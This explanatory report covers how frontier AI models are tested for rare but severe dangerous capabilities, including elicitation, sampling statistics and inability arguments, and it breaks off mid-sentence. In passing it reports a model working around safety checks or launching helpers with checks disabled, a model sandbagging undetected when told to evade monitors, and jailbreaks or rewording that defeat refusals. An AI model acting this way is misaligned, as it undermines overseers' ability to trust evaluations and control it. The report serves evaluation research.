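# Testing Frontier AI Models for Rare but Severe Dangerous Capabilities

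## How dangerous-capability tests work

Dangerous-capability testing assesses, usually before release, whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm. It concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which in 2026 include OpenAI's GPT-6 series and Anthropic's Claude models. These models answer requests written in ordinary language and can work through long tasks with software tools. Their answers are partly random, so the same request can produce a useless answer on one try and a good one on the next.

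A misuse capability is a model's ability to materially help a person cause severe harm, such as with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It tends to develop alongside general skill. For example, a model that can work out why a vaccine researcher's experiment failed can do the same for someone who intends harm. Developers therefore have to test for misuse capabilities, and an ordinary test can miss one if the model gives serious help on only a tiny share of requests or only after many attempts.

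*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) argues that developers should test both what harm a model can do and how inclined it is to do it. Leading developers then included such tests in their public safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023.

Developers still do most of the testing. Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Developers also give early access to outside evaluators such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, and Irregular, a security company that tests how well models carry out cyberattacks. Governments have testers too, notably the UK AI Security Institute. Outside evaluators work to tight deadlines. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the process ran from first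 access on October 26 to a final report on November 13, four days before OpenAI released the model.

### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation begins with a threat model, which describes who might do harm, how they would do it, and where they would get stuck. According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, several firms now build threat models for cyberattacks as part of their ordinary risk management and use them to design targeted tests. For biology, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has two main cases, a novice pursuing a known pathogen and an expert pursuing a new one. Specialists help the company identify the bottlenecks on each route. One is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratory workers learn at the bench and seldom write down.

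Once testers have identified a difficult step in producing a weapon, they write tasks that measure skill at it. For a test called TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves, planted realistic mistakes in them and described the failed results. There are three questions about each procedure, 156 in total, and because the procedures are not available online, a model cannot simply recall the answers. Testers never ask the model to produce a weapon, so a good score is evidence of skill at one difficult step.

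The next step is elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to get a model to show the most it can do. A clumsy prompt or a missing tool can make a capable model look weak. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an April 2025 technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, sets the standard as what a realistic adversary could achieve with their available money and skill, plus a margin because people keep finding better ways to use a model for months after its release. Elicitation can take a lot of time and computing power. When OpenAI tested whether Astra could break into a widely used web browser, it set the model to its highest reasoning effort, gave it web access and up to 64 helper agents, and did not let its experts offer any hints. The first working attack took 29 hours, so an evaluator who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. That attack succeeded against a build that turned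 out to lack some of the normal defences, and breaking into the official version took another 12 hours.

A person, a fixed rule or another model must also grade the answers. A fixed rule is enough for multiple-choice questions, but open-ended work requires judgement, and judges disagree. Anthropic asked experts to rate the help that Mythos 5.1 gave them on a scale from 0 (no better than textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (equal to a world-leading expert). Two chemists rated it equal to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The grading rules must also cover repeated attempts. Irregular set Astra ten long cyberattack exercises, and the model solved nine of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The first figure matters more if an attacker can try repeatedly.

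A test score means little without a comparison. OpenAI had 12 PhD experts take TroubleshootingBench, a biology test, and set the threshold at their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%. Astra scored 48.44%, above the threshold. On another biology test, which 19 PhD scientists had also taken, Astra scored 41.36%, below the threshold of 54%. OpenAI describes such thresholds as "indicative".

Developers use test results to judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, which they define in words. OpenAI has levels named High and Critical. Anthropic's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain known kinds of weapon with catastrophic potential, and deploy them. Its second, CB-2, is the ability to replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new kind. Deciding whether a test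 score meets such a definition takes considerable judgement, and developers often choose the more cautious answer. Anthropic concedes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and treats Mythos 5.1 as though it does. After strong results on cyberattack tests, OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out" the Critical level.

Deciding what to measure added danger against is also difficult. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes two options, a fixed baseline and one that moves as circumstances change, but does not choose between them. A fixed baseline is consistent, but it can hold back a careful developer while rivals continue with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline allows the accepted level of risk to rise gradually.

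When a model crosses a threshold, the developer usually has to add safeguards or show that the existing ones are adequate, but crossing it does not by itself prevent a release. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and released it after an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and the company's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient. *Claude Mythos*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, describes how Anthropic withheld an earlier model from the public because it was skilled at finding exploitable flaws in software, and gave it only to cybersecurity firms so that they could fix the flaws. Anthropic offers its later model, Mythos 5.1, in two configurations. The public gets Fable 5.1, which is the same model with stricter safeguards, and vetted organisations get the more permissive configuration.

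In the last step, the developer publishes a system card alongside the model, describing the tests, the results and the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) has separate parts for capabilities and safeguards. Its ratings, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), are Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports that cover all its models together. OpenAI keeps a fuller report on its safeguards internal because some of the detail would help attackers.

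### Refusals and abilities

Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests. A refusal is good evidence that this training worked on that request, but almost no evidence of whether the model could have done the task. Two cases from 2026 show this. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on running an online influence campaign, the finished model refused. A version without the refusals tried, but fell well short of what an autonomous operation would need. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the finished model also refused to get genetic designs past the security screening that DNA suppliers use. The version without refusals succeeded on the large majority of attempts, though by a known method that would be inconvenient in practice. An evaluator with access only to the finished models would have seen a refusal in both cases and could not have told which model was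 capable of the task.

"Helpful-only" or "low-refusal" models, which SecureBio calls "railfree", are versions of a model that lack the trained tendency to refuse requests. Evaluators run them without the filters that normally surround a model. The Frontier Model Forum says they are used because safety training hides abilities that people with modest resources can still reach, either through a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the refusals) or by training the model further themselves. Someone who stole the model could also run it without the developer's filters.

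Those filters, which developers call classifiers, are separate programs that block hazardous requests, adding a second layer of defence to the model's own refusals. SecureBio tested the two layers separately when it evaluated GPT-6.2 Astra on a similar screening task. With every safeguard in place, the model refused all requests. With the classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1% of them. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an update that refused every one. The railfree version refused nothing and scored 69.8% on the task. If SecureBio had tested only the fully protected model, it would have missed both the model's ability to do the task and the early version's low refusal rate without classifiers.

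Sometimes evaluators test a model that still refuses some questions and correct the score afterwards. The correction can move a score across a threshold. On a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below the expert threshold of 80%. OpenAI then counted the 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers as successes, which raised the score to 90%. SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out of the calculation, which here would give 38 right out of 44, or about 86%. OpenAI's method is more cautious because it credits the model with answers it might have got wrong.

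A model may perform below its full ability even after its refusals are removed. Anthropic's helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, which came from an earlier stage of training, still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. On one protein-prediction test, OpenAI's helpful-only model scored 0.35, while the release version of Astra scored 0.40. A model may also sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse than it can. Anthropic saw no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1 in internal use. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag without detection when instructed to evade its monitors.

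### Kinds of assessment

TroubleshootingBench is one test among dozens, and the Frontier Model Forum sorts the ways in which developers combine them into three kinds of assessment.

- A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an older one whose risk the developer has already judged, usually by running both on the same standard tests.
- A bottleneck assessment checks whether a model has a particular skill whose absence, in the view of experts, now stops most people from causing severe harm.
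- A threat simulation assessment acts out a large part of a harmful scenario with safe substitutes, for instance by giving some novices the model and others only ordinary resources and then comparing how far they get.

The order of testing depends largely on the time and resources each test requires. A relative assessment takes days and is often enough for a model that is clearly behind the frontier. A bottleneck assessment can take a couple of weeks. Threat simulations provide the most direct evidence available, but they need participants, laboratories and enough repetitions to tell an effect from noise, so the Forum suggests that developers might run them periodically instead of for every model. Each kind of test can give misleading results. Experts may have picked the wrong bottleneck, or a model that fails with today's tools may succeed with better ones next year. A simulation may also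 show no measurable help from the model because it had too few participants.

### The gap in scale

All these tests contain far fewer requests than a widely used model receives after release. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions, and ExploitGym, one of the larger cyberattack tests in the GPT-6 Astra card, has 869 challenges. If a model received one billion requests a day and gave a certain kind of dangerous answer once in a million requests, the public would receive about a thousand such answers a day. A single run of 869 requests would have less than a one in a thousand chance of producing even one.

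Repeating a test only slightly improves the chance of seeing an answer that a model gives once in a million times. SecureBio runs each model through its virology test at least ten times, but ExploitGym would have to be more than a thousand times larger for testers to expect even one such answer. OpenAI has run a much larger simulation, with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, to look for misbehaviour by the model itself. That simulation would probably also miss misbehaviour that occurs once in a million tasks.

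Some model behaviors appear only at very low rates. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety checks, or starting helper agents with the checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. These were faults in the model's own conduct, not misuse, but a misuse capability that appeared at a rate of 0.01% would show up about once in every 64 runs of a 156-question test.

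Evaluators choose test questions because they are hard or represent a bottleneck, not because they are typical of what people ask. OpenAI warns that error rates on its most difficult safety tests do not reflect those in ordinary traffic. A model could fail such a test often and cause little trouble in use, or pass it and then fail on a kind of request that nobody had thought to include.

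## What it means for a dangerous capability to be rare

A dangerous capability can be rare because few requests bring it out, because the same request brings it out only occasionally, or because few users have the skill and persistence to reach it. A test that is good at finding one kind of rare capability can miss the others. The basic vocabulary for this problem comes from software engineers, who faced an earlier version of it when programs passed long testing and then failed on some obscure input.

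### Failure regions

Paul Ammann and John Knight used the term "failure regions" for the parts of a program's input space that make it fail, in a paper included in Knight's 1987 progress report to NASA, *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*. The volume, shape and distribution of these regions determine how likely the program is to fail. To map several of them in programs that students had written to process radar tracks, they varied two inputs across a grid and held the others fixed. At the grid's resolution, the regions contained no inputs that worked, but their sizes differed enormously. A grid spacing of 0.2 was enough to map one region, while another required 0.000001.

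In *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, Bishop also found that all 30 faults in two programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor occupied solid, connected regions of the input space. One fault caused a failure only about once in 10,000 cycles on random inputs. It required particular values for only one or two input variables, so some of the others could vary over much of their range and still trigger it.

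*A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) identifies two properties of a faulty program that are fixed but unknown before testing starts. The failure rate is the share of all possible inputs that cause a failure. The failure pattern is where those inputs lie and what shape they form. Failing inputs tend to cluster, so the neighbours of a failing input will probably fail too.

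The idea of a failure region needs some adjustment for language models. An input to an ordinary program usually either works or fails, but a language model draws its answer partly at random, so a request produces the harmful result with some probability. The outcome also depends on the sampling settings, the tools and time available to the model, and the safeguards around it. A language model's failure region is therefore the set of inputs and conditions under which the harmful result is at least as probable as a threshold the evaluator sets. Ordinary software varies in this way to a lesser degree. Ammann and Knight mention "Heisenbugs", faults that can vanish when someone runs the same input again because events inside the system happen in a different order.

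### Rare requests, rare answers and rare users

Suppose users could send a million different requests. Model A always gives a dangerous answer to one of them and never to the rest. Model B gives a dangerous answer to each of them once in a million tries. Both have an average failure rate of one in a million.

An evaluator picks 100 requests at random and draws 10,000 answers to each. With Model B, those million answers have about a 63% chance of including a dangerous one. With Model A, the evaluator will find the failure only if the one bad request is among the 100, a chance of one in 10,000. If the evaluator instead drew one answer to each of the million requests, the test would certainly expose Model A and would still have about a 63% chance of exposing Model B. In practice, nobody has a complete list of requests, and real models mix the two patterns.

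A capability can also be rare because few users supply the right tools and keep the model working for long enough, even if the model succeeds reliably for those who do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual on cyberattack tasks, measured in turns or in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. One AISI task, a simulated attack on a company network, takes a human expert about 20 hours, and no tested model could solve it with fewer than 30 million tokens, as the technology news site The Decoder reported. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would have recorded a success rate of zero on these tasks, however often they repeated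 the test.

The barrier that keeps such users rare can fall quickly. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an average attempt cost about $10. Skill can also matter less. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find serious software flaws overnight and woke to a complete, working attack. A risk assessment that relies on users being unskilled or impatient therefore needs frequent revision.

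### Severity

How often a failure happens and how much damage it does are separate questions. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) separates them by scoring each answer for severity, choosing a threshold, and then estimating the probability that an answer reaches it. The paper studied runaway output rather than misuse. It estimated that, on its set of prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort had about a one in 3,000 chance of producing an answer of 20,000 tokens or more.

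Anthropic's tests show why frequency and severity should be reported separately. Carlini and colleagues ran models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash from 1 to 5, where 5 meant complete control over what the program did next. Claude Opus 4.6 produced about 250 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and one at tier 3. Mythos Preview produced 595 at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5. Those ten came from about 0.14% of the runs but matter far more than the 595, and an average severity score would have hidden them.

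### From one request to many

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a request's elicitation probability as the probability that one sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. This is the basic measure for a single request, and some researchers call it query risk. The direct way to estimate it is to send the request many times and count the answers that show the behaviour. If 3 answers in 1,000 do, the estimate is 0.3%.

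A deployed model receives many requests, each with its own elicitation probability p. Jones and colleagues call the chance of at least one failure among them the aggregate risk. It is easiest to calculate by working out the chance that nothing goes wrong. A request with elicitation probability p₁ produces no failure with probability 1 − p₁. If the model draws its answers independently, the chance that all n requests pass without a failure is the product of these terms, and the aggregate risk is whatever remains:

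aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If three requests have failure probabilities of 10%, 20% and 50%, the chance of no failure is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, so the aggregate risk is 64%.

Small probabilities build up over many requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The expected number of harmful answers is one a day, and the chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. (The paper rounds this chance to 1, which is the expected number, not the probability.) Over a week, the chance rises to 99.9%.

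Requests seldom carry equal risk. One request with a 10% elicitation probability adds as much to the expected number of failures as 100,000 requests at one in a million. Jones and colleagues therefore focused on the highest probabilities to forecast failures on requests they had not tested. They also point out that the total risk can be high even when no single request looks dangerous.

### One answer against 10,000

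Angell and colleagues measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it samples only one answer per request. They sent 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public safety test, to five small open models trained to refuse such requests. They sent the requests as written, without any jailbreak. They first took one answer to each request with greedy sampling, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. They then drew 10,000 answers to each request at a temperature of 1.0, a setting at which the model sometimes picks less probable tokens. A separate model trained as a grader scored every answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted 0.75 or more as harmful.

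| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one greedy answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of requests with a harmful answer rose from about 5 to about 232. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more after about 1,000 samples per request. A buyer who compared the two on a short test would have picked the model that fails on more requests under heavy use.

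Repetition explains much of the gap between one answer and 10,000, because the count kept rising as the researchers drew more answers at the same sampling setting. It does not explain the whole gap, because the comparison also changes that setting. The grader is a more serious concern. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would flag about 63% of requests across 10,000 answers per request. Olmo's rate was only 17.9%, so the grader was much more accurate than that on Olmo's answers, but some of the rare "failures" of every model may be grading errors. The models were also far weaker than frontier models, did not use extended reasoning and answered single messages. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about a frontier model behind several layers of safeguards, though testing could miss failures in the same way for any model whose answers are randomly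 sampled.

Researchers disagree about how many answers to sample per request. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that answers switched between refusal and compliance for 7.8% of requests even at a temperature of 0, and for 19.4% at 1.0. Relying on a single answer misclassified 7.6% of requests, and the paper recommends sampling at least three. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) drew 100 answers per request and concluded that three or fewer cannot establish that a model is free of failures. Three answers are often enough to learn what a model usually does with a request, but they would nearly always miss something it does once in a thousand tries.

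### The effect of harmless rewording

Angell and colleagues also asked another model, Grok-3, to rewrite each request in 25 ways without changing its meaning or trying to defeat the safeguards. Grok-3 refused to rewrite four requests, all about biosecurity, which left 309. Many of the probabilities were too small to measure by simply repeating each request, so the researchers used a statistical estimator that needs fewer samples.

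Rewording a request changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. This is an extreme case because it compares one wording with the worst of 25. But when the researchers directly sampled answers to the rewordings with the highest estimates, harmful answers did appear sooner, so the differences were not just an artifact of the estimator.

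In Ammann and Knight's radar programs, a small change to a failing input often left it inside the same failure region. But an AI model can respond very differently to two requests that mean the same thing to a person, so a safe answer to one wording is weak evidence that the model will answer another safely. An evaluator who tests each topic with one carefully chosen question could get a very low failure rate by luck.

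### Why a model has no single failure rate

A failure rate depends on which requests the evaluator sends. Bishop noted that in software, even a small shift in the inputs can greatly change the failure rate if those inputs lie close to a failure region. Eshra and colleagues measured the effect in language models. They used a second model to generate random prompts, then replaced it with another, which changed the kinds of prompts generated. The estimated probability of runaway output or endless repetition changed by up to two orders of magnitude, and neither set of prompts gave consistently higher figures. They conclude that changing the prompts changes the quantity being measured, so the two sets do not provide estimates of a single underlying failure rate.

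One response is to test models on requests that resemble real use. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write a new final reply to each. The resulting rate is more relevant to ordinary users than a score on hard test questions. But it applies to the period the conversations came from, and OpenAI warns that traffic changes over time. It may also be a poor measure of how the model responds to an attacker, whose requests make up a tiny part of that traffic.

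The rate also depends on elicitation. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The rate can even differ between versions of a model that share a name. In AISI's tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a simulated attack that no model had solved before.

Graders also differ. Jones and colleagues used three measures of whether a model had given dangerous chemical or biological information: the probability of a specific harmful text, the probability of a key word within that text, and whether the key word appeared anywhere in a sampled answer. For the same model and requests, the probability of the key word was necessarily higher than that of the full text. The key word is also easier to produce by accident and can appear in a useless answer.

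A statement such as "the model fails once in 100,000 requests" is therefore incomplete without details of which version of the model the evaluator tested, which requests they used, how much effort they put in, and who judged the results. Two rates for the same model can differ a hundredfold and both be correct because these conditions differed.

### Safeguard failure and underlying ability

The rates in Angell and colleagues' experiment mostly describe how often a model's refusals fail. They are not estimates of how often the model would succeed at a difficult dangerous task if it tried. For a protected model, both have to happen before a user gets serious help:

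chance of serious help = chance that the safeguards fail × chance that the model then succeeds

Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 0.1% of attempts. It might be capable of succeeding every time but have safeguards that fail on one request in 1,000. Or it might have no working safeguards and be capable of succeeding only once in 1,000 tries. An evaluator who sees only the final answers might not be able to distinguish these cases, but the risks are quite different. If someone finds a reliable jailbreak for the capable model, or steals it and runs it without filters, its success rate could rise from 0.1% to 100%. The weak model's rate would stay at 0.1%, because it has no working safeguards to bypass.

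Evaluators often measure ability with the safeguards off. For *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular tested the model without the protections that OpenAI uses in the released product, and it solved 19 of 197 challenges against real software and hardware. Irregular cautions against treating this result as a measure of the protected model's real-world risk. It also points out that each solved challenge was a successful break-in to a widely used system, so a success rate of about 10% still shows that the model can break into such systems.

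A low success rate can also be an early sign of an ability that later models show more often. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The two earlier successes had already shown that a language model could do the task. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reports a similar jump on its own challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

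### When a rare success is cheap

The risk from a capability that succeeds 1% of the time depends largely on how much the failed attempts cost. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes a measure called expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If an attempt costs $1 and succeeds 1% of the time, the expected cost per success is $100, which many attackers could afford.

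Irregular's own results show that a task with a lower success rate can be cheaper to complete. A model solved a cryptography challenge in 1.7% of attempts, at $3.81 per attempt, for an expected cost of $224 per success. It solved a challenge that involved moving through a network in 4.16% of attempts, but each attempt cost $40.18, so the expected cost per success was $965, more than four times as much.

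The expected cost is an average, so an attacker who wants to be fairly sure of success must budget more. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives the number of independent attempts needed for a probability s of at least one success as log(1 − s) / log(1 − p), rounded up, where p is the success rate per attempt. If p is zero, no number of attempts is enough. For a 95% chance, a task with a 10% success rate needs 29 attempts and one with a 2% rate needs 149. In the $1 example above, $100 buys only about a 63% chance, and a 95% chance costs $299.

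These calculations apply to one task with a constant success rate. *The Retry Tax* (2026) describes what happens when success rates differ between tasks. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. The average success rate is 50%, which suggests about two attempts per success. But the hard tasks need ten attempts on average, and they make up 90% of the tasks that fail on the first attempt. An evaluator who reports one average number of attempts for the whole set can therefore make the hardest tasks, which may be the most dangerous, seem to need far fewer attempts than they do.

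Retrying is also useful only to someone who can tell when an attempt has succeeded. This can be easy in software. Carlini and colleagues used a tool that detects memory errors automatically. They had earlier sent the makers of Firefox 112 flaws found by Opus 4.6, and all of them proved real. They ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD for less than $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be, so the cost of finding that flaw is closer to the full $20,000, minus the value of the several dozen other findings.

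Much of biology and chemistry has no such easy check. Even the chemists who rated Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic disagreed sharply about how useful its help was, so a novice with one good answer among 100 plausible ones may be unable to identify it without trying each in a laboratory. A 1% success rate is therefore probably less alarming in these fields than in cyberattacks, unless someone finds an easy way to check the answers.

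Even for cyberattacks, cost per success can be misleading. An attacker with many possible targets can fail against hundreds of systems and move on, but a state that wants to enter one well-defended system may get only a few attempts before the defenders notice. For that state, the success rate per attempt matters more than the cost. Costs also vary with the attacker's skill and fall over time. Irregular suggests that a task costing $500 today might cost $50 in a year.

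The cost per success also depends on the budget the evaluator sets for each attempt. AISI and Irregular found that as this budget increases, the cost per success first falls, because more attempts succeed, and then rises, because the extra money goes into attempts that have already gone wrong. Testing at only one budget can therefore make an attack look more expensive than it would be for someone who had found the budget with the lowest cost per success.

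*AIChipBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that design chips, notes that the cost per success is undefined if no attempt succeeds. Irregular therefore asks evaluators to report how much they spent on a task before giving up. A task still unsolved after $10,000 of computing is much better evidence of a limit on the model's ability than one abandoned after $2.

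## Testing for presence and testing for absence

Evaluators run a positive test to show that a model can produce a harmful result. They run a negative test to support the claim that it cannot, or that it does so less often than a stated rate. Both tests can use the same questions. A single rating can require both kinds of evidence. For example, to rate GPT-6.2 Astra for biology, OpenAI had to decide whether the model had reached the High level and whether it had also reached Critical.

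Bukkapatnam and Karuturi write in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* that evaluators readily show that a model can do something but rarely give rigorous statistical evidence that it cannot. They reanalysed published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings came from tests too small to support the policy claims based on them.

### Other meanings of the terms

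Software engineers also use "positive" and "negative" to describe a test's inputs. A positive test gives a program the inputs its designers expected, and a negative test gives it invalid or unexpected ones. NIST's *Negative Testing*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, gives the example of typing a letter where a program requires a number and checking that an error message appears. OpenSSF's *Negative Testing* (2025), from a foundation for open-source security, calls such tests vital because many security requirements take the form "X should never happen". By this definition, sending a model a forbidden request is a negative test even if the evaluator hopes to show that the safeguards fail.

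*Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) describes the "positive test strategy", a tendency to test a hypothesis on cases where one expects to find the thing in question. Its main illustration is a 1960 experiment in which the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other triples. Someone who guessed "increasing by 2" would typically try triples such as 6, 8, 10 and be told each time that they fitted the rule. But the rule was "any increasing numbers", so only a triple that the person expected to fail, such as 2, 4, 7, could reveal the mistake.

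The same habit can mislead an evaluator. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests produce a dangerous answer, and that the evaluator has marked 100 requests as suspect, 60 of them correctly. Testing the marked requests will show that 40 are harmless, but it cannot reveal the 40 dangerous requests among the 9,900 unmarked ones. Klayman and Ha give the example of a university that can follow only the students it admits, and so never learns which rejected applicants would have done well.

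Klayman and Ha still see value in this strategy, because when something is rare, looking where one expects it is often the quickest way to find out that a hypothesis is wrong. In the example above, a marked request has a 40% chance of contradicting the evaluator's expectation, and an unmarked one has a chance of about 0.4%. But the errors among the marked requests are false alarms, and missed dangers among the unmarked ones are usually worse. Klayman and Ha recommend examining people who tested negative for a serious communicable disease, because a missed case is worse than an unnecessary treatment.

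Testers can look for missed cases more efficiently by starting from known ones, as meteorologists do when they study the weather in places where tornadoes have occurred. For AI, some of the known cases come from real misuse. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) suggests using evidence of how people misuse AI systems to decide what to test. This evidence arrives only after the misuse has begun, and it is incomplete because malicious users try to hide what they do.

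### Why one success outweighs many failures

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed in 1969 that testing can show the presence of bugs in a program but never their absence. In *Structured programming*, he explained that a program has far too many possible inputs for anyone to demonstrate its correctness by sampling them. He wanted programmers to prove correctness from the text of the program instead. The newsletter post *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes an exception for functions with a finite set of inputs, because a tester can try them all.

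Testers cannot try every possible request on a frontier model because there are far too many. Even trying them all would not show that a capability is absent, because the model might answer the same request differently next time. There is also no program text from which to prove what the model cannot do. Goldstein and Sastry noted in 2024 that researchers lacked robust techniques for examining a model's internals, so testers could learn about its abilities only by changing the inputs and observing the outputs.

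A success that testers can reproduce shows that the model has the ability, if the grader judged it correctly. A failure shows only that the ability did not appear with the prompts, tools and budget used. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) expresses this difference as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if the model has the ability divided by its probability if the model lacks it. If a procedure has a probability ε of reporting an ability that the model lacks, a reproduced success has a likelihood ratio of 1/ε.

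Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has an ability, or odds of 1 to 9. A success from a procedure with a 5% false-positive rate multiplies those odds by 20, which raises the probability to about 69%. Kaur's formula assumes that the procedure would certainly find the ability if the model had it. If the procedure would find it only half the time, a success multiplies the odds by 10, and the probability rises to about 53%. Checking the result again, for instance with a different grader, can reduce the chance of error and make the evidence much stronger.

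The value of a null result depends on how likely the test was to find the ability if the model had it. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 50% probability that a model has the ability and uses a procedure that never gives false positives. If the procedure finds the ability in nine out of ten models that have it, a null result lowers the probability to about 9%. If it finds the ability in only one out of a thousand, the probability stays almost exactly 50%. Evaluators can measure this detection rate on a positive control, a reference model known to have the ability, but according to Kaur they almost never report it.

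Kaur also argues that critics of safety tests go too far when they dismiss null results altogether. A null result can be strong evidence about how often a model fails, as long as the failures would be fairly common. A test of 520 prompts is about 14 times more likely to produce no harmful answers if the true rate is 0.5% than if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times more likely if the rate is 0.05% than if it is 0.1%.

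Kaur concludes that at a rate of 1%, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. This is correct but easy to misread, because both results favour the lower rate. A model that fails 1% of the time should produce about five harmful answers in 520, so one is fewer than expected. That one answer would still prove that the model can produce harmful output, and for the most severe harms, that may matter most.

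A model that succeeds at a safe substitute for a dangerous task might still fail at the real one. In Goldstein and Sastry's framework, evaluators first ask whether a system can do a harmful task "just once", and success at a closely related task can be enough to treat the danger as plausible. They then measure how well and how reliably the system does the task, and at what cost compared with other methods. A rare success can show that a model has an ability without showing that anyone would find it useful.

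Tests that fail to find a dangerous capability create a more systematic error. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is usually a lower bound on the worst that the model could do. Most evaluations therefore tend to underestimate worst-case risk.

### The argument from inability

A developer that wants to use negative test results to justify releasing a model needs an inability argument. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) describes this as an argument that a model could not carry out a dangerous action even if it were motivated to and nothing else prevented it. Evaluators can support the argument directly, by having the model attempt the action, or indirectly, by showing that the model lacks a skill the action requires. Tests of biological weapons skills are mostly indirect, while many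 cyberattack tests are direct.

Google DeepMind published an inability argument about a different risk, that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model might secretly pursue its own aims. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the company argued that the model could cause severe harm this way only if it had both the stealth of a top human expert and a good awareness of its own situation, and that it lacked at least one of the two. The evidence came from proxy tasks, which are easier or safer tasks that stand in for the real one. The argument would fail if a model could cause the harm without one of those skills, or if the proxy tasks had missed a skill that the model had. The reviewers found it unusually explicit for a public safety argument, which makes such weak points easier to find.

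*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, identifies two premises that arguments of this kind often need:

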